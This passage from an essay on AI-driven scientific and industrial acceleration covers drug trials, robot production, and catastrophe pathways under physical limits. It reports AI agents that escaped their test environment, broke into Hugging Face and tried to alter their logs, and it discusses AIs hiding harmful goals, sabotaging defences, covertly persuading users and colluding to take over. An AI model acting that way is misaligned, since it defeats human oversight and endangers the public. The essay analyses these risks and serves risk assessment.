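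In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, researchers spend four years working out what to make, and trials and production take the other six. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the first stage takes about two weeks, but the whole programme still takes just over six years, which is about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even instant thinking would barely improve on that. Real programmes would probably gain less, because some of the first four years is spent on laboratory work.

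The number of new drugs can grow much more than the speed of any one programme. It depends on how many candidates enter trials and what share of them succeed, as these made-up figures show:

| | Candidates entering trials each year | Share that succeed | New drugs a year | Trials and production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 | 6 years |
| More candidates | 300 | 10% | 30 | 6 years |
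| Better candidates | 100 | 30% | 30 | 6 years |
| Both | 300 | 30% | 90 | 6 years |

Tripling the success rate of drug candidates produces as many drugs as tripling the number of candidates would, but without needing three times as many trials and the patients, doctors and money to run them. In either case, the first extra drugs reach patients six years after the candidates enter trials.

Amodei thinks the trials themselves could be much shorter, because they take so long largely to detect the small benefits of drugs that barely work. The standard formula for trial size supports part of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual significance level, researchers need about 16/d² patients in each of two groups, where d is the effect divided by the ordinary variation between patients (one standard deviation). Each group therefore needs about 400 patients when d is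 0.2, but only 25 when d is 0.8.

A trial of 50 people is much easier to fill than one of 800, but it would miss most rare side effects. A stronger drug also doesn't shorten the wait when the outcome takes years to appear. Drugs against ageing are the extreme case, because ageing takes decades. Amodei suggests that researchers could use biological markers of ageing as an early signal, provided that a drug can't improve the markers without slowing ageing, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

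Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks that roughly two months would have been enough. He assumes that a drug that works very well could get through the whole process in roughly a year. The vaccines were a favourable case, because the disease was spreading so fast that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared.

Whether a round of trials takes one year or six matters most when curing a disease takes several attempts, each building on the results of the last. Ten one-year rounds fit in a decade, but only one full six-year round and part of a second. Amodei's forecast allows for "a few tries", so it depends on trials becoming much shorter than in the ten-year example.

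### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI has already made the early stages of drug research much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported a test in which Claude models designed protein binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Designing a binder is an early step towards many drugs and has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of individual designs worked. If each design had an independent 22% chance of working, a laboratory that tested ten would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked.

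Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that read, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Robin also identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness.

A protein that binds to its target may still fail as a medicine, because it may be harmful or do nothing for the disease. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, published in *Scientific American* in September, Hall reported that AI had sped up mathematics far more than drug discovery or experimental biology. AI companies may soon have more direct experience of the later stages of drug development. According to R&D World, Anthropic is starting its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, partly to learn how the process works. This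 resembles Reed's suggestion that AI companies will enter industries to get the practice their models lack.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

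Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time it saves. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the burden was highest in health and life sciences. A biologist may have to check a prediction about a protein by making the protein and testing it.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. If most are poor, a longer list adds little to science. If AI can pick out the best ones, laboratories could make more discoveries without running more experiments. However, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could mean more results but fewer important ones.

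More automated laboratories would help with the backlog. But James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, told Hall that these labs can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. The labs can also be prohibitively expensive.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much the remaining physical work limits the gains from AI. It draws on about 207,000 classified research sessions from August and September, a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI with today's abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and output in those fields could rise 15- to 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and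 chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

The research team calls these figures scenarios rather than forecasts. In the simplest model, where no task can substitute for another, a 16-fold limit means about 6% of the original work still needs people. In the ten-year drug programme, trials and production take 60% of the time. Extra staff can share the remaining 6% of a statistician's work, but they can't do much to shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for two years.

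*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The most common reason they gave was that research tasks would take less time. A backlog could still grow, however, because finishing some tasks sooner doesn't remove the others.

### The case for a century in a decade

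In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader forecast than Amodei's. They think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less. They measure AI's research effort by multiplying the computing power used for training, the efficiency of algorithms and the computing power used to run models. They estimate that this product grows at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

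They describe the first as growing 600 times faster, based on annual increases of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing how often each doubles instead gives a ratio of about 80, which is still very large.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do almost all the intellectual work in research. They think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one.
2. AI research effort keeps growing for another ten years. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year.
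3. A century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
4. Experiments and equipment slow things down. To allow for this, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten.
5. Even the conservative scenario exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand.

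A rough calculation shows where a figure like 600 comes from. If research effort grew by 4% a year for a century, the total would be about 1,260 times what the world now does in a year. To fit that into a decade, effort would have to average 126 times today's level. If effort grew at a steady rate, it would end the decade about 850 times as high as it started.

If researchers duplicated much of each other's work, the required growth in research effort would be much larger. If doubling the number of researchers made progress only 41% faster, effort would have to grow about 25,000-fold. That is more than 10,000-fold but far less than ten-million-fold, so duplication alone doesn't refute the argument.

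The allowance for experiments, which multiplies the requirement by ten, is much more questionable because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, progress has a ceiling, as AI research does when experiment compute runs short. The next table applies the same formula to science in general, assuming that thinking and experiments matter equally, the number of experiments stays fixed, and the supply of thinking is unlimited from the first day.

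| Elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments | Highest possible research effort, compared with today | Progress in a decade, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15 years |
| 0.83 | 30 times | 65 years |
| 0.875 | 128 times | 100 years |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI would fit only about 15 years of progress into ten. Fitting in a century would require an elasticity of nearly 0.9 or many more experiments. Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole, and it surely differs between fields.

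MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as materials science and biochemistry, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most useful experiments. They also argue that society would have strong reasons to run more experiments, first by moving people into laboratory work and later by using robots. These replies are strong because the table assumes a fixed number of experiments, while a rich society with cheap AI would run more.

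They also point out that the headline forecast averages progress across fields, which makes it easier to meet. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced by far more than a century. But a century of progress concentrated in mathematics would leave hospitals roughly unchanged in 2040, and it would count for little by Cotra's measure, which tracks physical technology.

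### Factories that build factories

Robots could relieve the shortage of experiments and equipment, but someone has to build them first. Today, extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them. That limit would disappear if AI could operate the machines and the machines could make more of themselves. Robots would mine metal, assemble more robots and build new factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

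Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast such an economy could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses official American tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it needs. The calculation replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy has to produce like any other goods. It then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can expand together fastest. The economy has to produce all the necessary inputs in proportion, because a shortage of any one would hold back the rest.

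Physical output could double roughly every year without any new technology. At that pace, an automated sector that began at 1% of today's industrial output would overtake it in under seven years. Robots make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost, or in the cost of chips, would hardly change this growth rate. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

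Published estimates of the doubling time vary a great deal, mainly because they describe different stages:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world economy | 15 years | Hanson |
| Electricity generation after AGI arrives | 4 years, then 2 years | Binder |
| Automated economy that avoids fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years | Binder |
| Automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months | Binder |
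| Automated economy that reinvests as much as it can | About 1 year | Binder |
| Industry at its fastest | A few years down to days | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

The first row comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. The fastest estimates in the last row are based on living things, some of which can copy themselves in days. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes a possible route to such speeds in three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and finally AI develops manufacturing that places individual atoms. Only the first phase resembles anything industry can do now.

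The early years would be slow, because even a sector that doubles every year starts small. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of expensive equipment, so generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

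In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Denain and Rivière reach a lower figure for humanoid robots by looking at particular factories and parts. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

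Two delays explain most of the difference from today's rapid growth. The first is building new factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car plant can take less than a year. The second is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, so suppliers could expand production 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

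Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Binder includes that loop and so gets faster growth. But Binder's tables combine many products into each industry, which can hide a shortage of one specialised part. Such shortages can take years to fix. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from scratch, even with government money and extreme urgency.

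Once the loop is running, the starting number matters less than the doubling time. At a constant ten million humanoids a year, producing a billion would take a century. If production started at ten million a year and doubled every year, the billionth would be built in the seventh year.

Binder considers several things that might stop the loop. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could all move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. Cheap oil would run out, but mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would do little harm. Laws could slow the build-out, but Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to sustain, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon have a much larger industrial base than one that refused them.

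The calculation shows what machines could do if people chose to build as fast as possible. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but "say[s] very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables don't cover planning permission, war, public opposition or how much of their income people would choose to spend rather than invest.

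### Months for AI, years for everything else

Together, these mechanisms suggest an intermediate scenario in which AI capability rises within months and physical technology changes over years. The table sketches this scenario from the point when AI can do nearly all intellectual work. Its dates come from sources that make different assumptions.

| Time after AGI | AI and computational research | Physical technology |
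|---|---|---|
| First year | AI may become superintelligent; mathematics, software and simulation advance quickly | Laboratories start on better experiments, and companies start building factories |
| Years 2 to 4 | Research effort keeps growing | Robot production reaches millions a year, and electricity generation doubles |
| Years 5 to 7 | AI designs far more than anyone can build or test | Electricity generation doubles again, and the first drugs from six-year programmes reach patients |
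| Years 8 to 10 | AI directs much of industry | Automated industry doubles every year or two, and biology may be decades ahead of its old path |

This resembles Cotra's slow takeoff in how physical technology changes, but AI itself improves before machines do much of the physical work. For several years, the world could have superintelligent AI but mostly familiar roads, power stations and hospitals.

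Physical technology could move faster if AI found ways around the limits. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong post about the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. An accurate simulation of human biology, for instance, would rule out many drug candidates before they failed in trials. A government that feared losing a war might also skip the trials. Forecasts based on these limits would be most wrong if AI could develop atomic-scale manufacturing with existing laboratory equipment, because the years spent building robots and factories would then be a poor guide to what came next.

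The scenario could also be too fast, even if AI capability rises as quickly as the table assumes. Simulations need data to check them against, and for many diseases those data would have to come from the slow experiments that the simulations are meant to replace. Investors might hesitate to build factories whose designs could be obsolete before they opened. Many communities might refuse the new power stations. Such delays would eventually slow AI progress too, because AI needs the chips and electricity that the expanding industry was supposed to supply.

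## Which catastrophes a slower outside world would prevent

If AI capability rose within months while factories and hospitals changed over years, some catastrophes would be harder to cause, but some would also be harder to stop. To compare the two effects, we can split the chance of a catastrophe by a given date into three factors:

1. **Capability:** the chance that AI able to cause the catastrophe, or to help someone cause it, exists by then.
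2. **Harm:** the chance that, if it exists, a person or the AI itself turns it into a serious attack in the real world.
3. **Failed defence:** the chance that, if such an attack happens, nobody stops or contains it in time.

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the three factors. With made-up values of 80%, 25% and 30%, it is 6%. Slow laboratory work might halve the second factor, because an attacker needs a laboratory, and double the third, because vaccine makers need one too. The chance of catastrophe would still be 6%.

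| Limit | Capability | Harm | Failed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute and long training runs | Arrives later | No direct effect | Less likely, if people use the extra time |
| Learning from real use | Arrives later for skills that are hard to practise | Little effect | More likely where defenders need those skills |
| Safety testing and cautious adoption | Little effect | Barely slows a hostile user | More likely, because defenders adopt AI slowly |
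| Laboratory work | Little effect | Slows attacks that use biology | More likely, because treatments take time to develop |
| Manufacturing and construction | Little effect at first | Slows attacks that need robots or weapons | More likely where defenders need equipment |

A limit's effect on risk also depends on how long it lasts. If a shortage of robots rules out an AI takeover before 2032, it may still leave the chance of one by 2040 unchanged. The shortage would then only delay the risk, unless people used the extra years to improve their defences.

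### The first user and the last

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra told Narayanan that they were asking different questions. Narayanan was asking when AI would transform the whole economy, which depends on the most cautious adopters, such as those in medicine and law. Cotra was asking when AI would first have explosive consequences anywhere. A first disaster needs only one reckless or hostile user, who won't wait for a regulator's approval.

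Some users may adopt a new AI system decades before others. Suppose a thousand organisations each adopt it after a random wait, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. On average, the first adopts it after about four days and the last after about 75 years. If only ten of the thousand are reckless or hostile, the first of those ten adopts it after about a year on average.

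Having the system doesn't guarantee a successful attack, but more attempts make a disaster more likely. If a hundred people each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed attack warns people and a defence that stops one attacker may stop many.

Narayanan puts a lot of weight on such warnings. If weak models spread first, people can use their experience with them to build defenses before stronger ones arrive. Cotra is less sure that the dangers will grow gradually enough for this to work. Cotra also worries that powerful AIs might cooperate against people, in which case defenders couldn't rely on some AIs to restrain others.

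### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or factory, and AI can already carry out a sophisticated one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these networks without human help in every completed run. In April, a model had for the first time completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The harder network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

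*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. The runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

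The test provides much less evidence about harm and defence. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for AI that can attack well-protected systems in new ways without human guidance.

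Safeguards are most useful while attackers depend on a company's own service, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but warns that this finding doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

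In principle, AI can speed up cyber defence as much as attack. Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace, although they note that human organisations may slow the defenders. In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained why defenders may be slower (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Automated tools work well when they get a clear signal of success. An attacker's software can detect at once whether it got in, but a defender often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it should protect, so a person has to weigh each action.

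These are the two obstacles Narayanan describes for AI in general, slow feedback and costly errors. In cybersecurity, they fall mainly on the defence.

Real-world attacks have so far grown more slowly than the capability. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same situation in early November. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

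Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that cheap open models had helped make the attacks possible. Organisations that patch quickly may therefore become safer while slow ones become easier targets. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

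In 2025 Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in a fairly good position, but said that if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved, that would be a reason to consider slowing AI down. Narayanan wanted to measure that balance with regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. AISI's test had no defenders, so it can't show whether the balance has shifted.

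Speed limits in the outside world do little to lower the near-term risk of a major cyberattack, and slow adoption by defenders may raise it. These limits could also make the damage worse. If an attack destroyed equipment in power stations, for example, the length of the blackout would depend on how fast people could make and install replacements.

### Persuasion

AI can also persuade people without physical equipment, but it needs their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British political issues. AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations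 for a charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These conversations lasted a median of about 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. The study gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their mind.

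The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, roughly a tenfold difference.

Part of that difference arises because two in five people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. But adjusting for this raises the covert effect to only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. A more forceful argument would also be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, people rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

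The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Limited attention therefore lowers the near-term risk that AI will talk a whole population into something disastrous. But a one-point shift can still decide a close election, and chatbots may get more chances to persuade people as people rely on them more. The protection is much weaker when an attacker needs to convince only a few people, such as a minister or the staff who oversee an AI. These people may already have long conversations with AI at work, and neither experiment tested that kind of persuasion.

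### Engineered disease

Physical limits do slow an attacker trying to engineer a disease. AI can give expert advice, but the attacker still needs materials and equipment, and laboratory work often fails. Narayanan would strengthen these obstacles by having suppliers screen sensitive orders and check who is placing them.

However, attackers can skip some of the steps that slow drug development. Much of a drug programme's time goes on trials to show that the medicine is safe and effective. Someone making a weapon doesn't have to prove that it is safe or get a regulator's approval.

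The defenders' problem gets worse once a disease is spreading. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself. People have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Slow manufacturing can therefore hold back defence more than attack, even if AI speeds up design for both.

A simple example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose 100 people catch a new disease and the number of infections doubles every week:

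| Time since the first 100 infections | Infections if nothing slows the spread |
|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 51,000 |
| 19 weeks | 52 million |
| 26 weeks | 6.7 billion |

The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took about nine months to get from the first human trials to authorisation. This outbreak would have reached everyone long before then. If trials and authorisation took nine weeks, only about 51,000 people would have caught the disease, but if factories then needed ten more weeks to make enough doses, that number would grow a thousandfold. The table shows a worst case, since real outbreaks slow down as people isolate or become immune, but it still shows why instant vaccine design would not be enough.

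The limits on laboratory work lower the near-term chance that someone makes a biological weapon, mainly because few people have the necessary skills and equipment. That protection would weaken if AI could guide many more people through the work. After a release, the slowness of physical work would also give the disease more time to spread. It is unclear which effect is larger. Narayanan says the world is in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to the risk. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological skills could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

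### Loss of control inside an AI company

A company could lose control of its AI before the outside world had adopted it. The AI already runs on powerful computers, and if it does the company's research, it also helps build its own successors. Chan and colleagues worry that people would lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. An AI with harmful goals might then pass those goals on to its successors.

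They describe an incident in which OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal AI agents to work separately on cyber tests. The agents found a way to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter records of their actions. Martin says models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer.

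None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that AI can act outside its intended environment while it is still being tested. Slower adoption by customers would not have prevented that.

Slow human oversight makes the problem worse. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a company would make ten months' worth of progress at today's pace during a one-month safety review. Unless the company paused for the review, the reviewers would always be judging an outdated model.

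An AI that had escaped control would still need a way to cause a catastrophe, such as one of the other pathways in this section. It would also depend on people for electricity and new chips until machines could produce both. Until then, people who noticed the danger might be able to shut it down. But an AI that understood this would have a strong reason to hide its goals until it no longer needed people.

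Speed limits in the outside world therefore leave the near-term risk of losing control largely unchanged, but may delay the worst consequences. They don't help much if an AI can copy itself onto other computers before anyone reacts. Narayanan thinks people should assume that every model will be able to do this.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A small group could use AI to seize power from inside a government or company that people already obey. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. For example, a group with secret access to the strongest AI might use it to win over key decision-makers.

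A group trying to seize power usually needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. If AI did their jobs, the group would need much less cooperation. Slow adoption of AI helps because people who still do these jobs can refuse orders. Slow manufacturing helps too, since a government can't replace most of its soldiers with robots until enough robots have been built.

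But slow adoption can also increase the group's advantage. If the group had the newest AI while courts, journalists and political opponents used much weaker systems, they might not discover the plan in time. Chan and colleagues suggest that spreading AI capabilities more widely could help preserve checks on power. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone could use a company's AI, the company could still influence public debates by choosing which positions the AI will argue for.

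Physical limits therefore delay a seizure of power that depends on replacing people with machines, but they do little to stop one that uses existing institutions and needs the support of only a few key people. If AI spreads slowly, the second kind may become more likely to succeed.

### Takeover that needs robots and industry

An AI that wanted to survive without people would need machines to mine materials, maintain power stations and make chips. This pathway depends most directly on the speed of the physical world.

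Denain and Rivière's more cautious estimate is that factories could be making up to three million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks, only a little over 1% of the world's workforce. An AI would not need most of what the economy produces, such as food and clothing, so it could manage with far fewer workers than people need. But it would still need a long chain of specialised factories that people now run.

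These limits make a takeover of this kind much less likely in the next few years, but the protection may not last. If the number of robots doubled every year, ten million would become 320 million in five years. An AI could also take political control much earlier and pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the physical work. In *AI 2027*, the AIs secure their position well before they kill anyone. In that case, the years needed to build robots would delay the deaths but not prevent the takeover.

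### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

People could spend those years improving their defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario largely ignores this possibility. In the scenario's race ending, the leading AI gains almost unlimited economic and destructive power, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Buterin calls this inconsistent, because the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

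Buterin applies the argument to disease, hacking and persuasion. Cleaner air, early detection and stronger immunity would make it much harder for a pandemic to spread unnoticed. AI that finds software flaws would help attackers at first, but developers could eventually use it to find flaws before releasing a product. People facing an extremely persuasive AI could use a slightly weaker one of their own to check its arguments.

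These defences would work at scale only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
2. The leading AI can't hack and disable everyone's defences at once.
3. It doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

The defences would not have to guarantee victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

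Kokotajlo denies that the scenario is inconsistent, arguing that the leading AI companies would absorb or defeat their rivals during 2028. The AIs that cured cancer would then also be the ones planning the takeover, and no independent competitor would be left to build defences. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski adds that these AIs could fail to produce defences that threatened their plans, or produce poor versions of them.

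Tom Davidson thinks people might be able to detect such sabotage. A company could ask both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about which projects mattered, so an AI could run many impressive ones while neglecting the few that would stop it, and nobody could prove bad intent. His objection seems plausible for complicated research, but less convincing for measures that people already understand, such as air filters, which don't need a superintelligence to invent them.

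The two also disagree about how far behind defenders can safely be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson replies that a takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month delay seems acceptable.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast industry is growing. The table compares two sides whose industries grow at the same rate, but one side started six months earlier.

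| Time for industry to double | Size of the leader's industry relative to the other side's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Binder calculates that an automated economy would double about once a year, which supports Davidson on factories and robots. AI research could move much faster. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate. A slow physical world therefore protects defenders more against a robot army than against hacking or a strategy they hadn't thought of.

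Kokotajlo also argues that a country could survive one attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers but lose to robots and drones that AI had built in the United States and China. But this reply depends on those countries having already had an industrial explosion, the part of the scenario that physical limits are most likely to delay.

Having several advanced AIs might not help if all of them had harmful goals. In the same discussion, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggests that they could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson sees no reason they would deal only with one another, since people could also offer an AI something in return for exposing the rest. Finnveden supports trying such deals but doubts that people would offer enough.

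Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of efforts to build superintelligence, questions whether people would build defences in time. He asks why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. The example is narrow, but it exposes a weakness in Buterin's argument, because governments and building owners would still have to decide to install good defences even if AI made them cheap. Buterin accepts that many of the defences would be unrealistic on a short schedule today, but replies that the world in *AI 2027* moves much faster.

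Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick biological attack in the scenario, and agrees with Buterin that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. However, an AI that saw a high risk of failure could wait. If it already controlled most industrial growth, each year of waiting would make an eventual attack more likely to succeed, unless defences improved just as fast.

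## Racing for a lead

A government trying to be the first to reach AGI asks how large a lead it needs. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or fears that a rival will. Bostrom defined such an advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Cotra describes it as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else. She thinks the first country to build AGI would probably have that ability if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons.

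### What a lead is worth

One way to value a lead is to multiply its length by how many times faster progress has become. The result is how long the follower would need, at the old pace, to reach the leader's current position.

| Pace compared with the old one | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 months | 9 months | 3 years |
| 2 times | 4 months | 1 year | 4 years |
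| 10 times | 20 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | 17 years | 50 years | 200 years |

This assumes that the leader has kept up the faster pace for the whole lead. The advantage also depends on the field. AI research might run at a hundred times its old pace while weapons improved at only twice theirs, because people or machines still have to build and test weapons. A six-month lead would then equal fifty years of progress at the old pace in AI, but only one year in weapons.

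Whether a lead grows depends on the type of growth, as Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The ratio between leader and follower stays the same if every AI improves exponentially, but widens if the growth rate itself rises. The next table shows this for software efficiency, using the earlier formula with a first doubling that takes six months. The follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later.

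| Time since the leader started | Slowing (r = 0.7) | Steady (r = 1) | Accelerating (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 18 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.7 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 10 times |

The follower stays six months behind the leader in all three columns. With accelerating growth, that lag leaves it with a tenth of the leader's efficiency after two years.

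Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred. Whoever made the discovery could use the added power to find the other big improvements first, and a small lead might then become permanent.

### The case for racing

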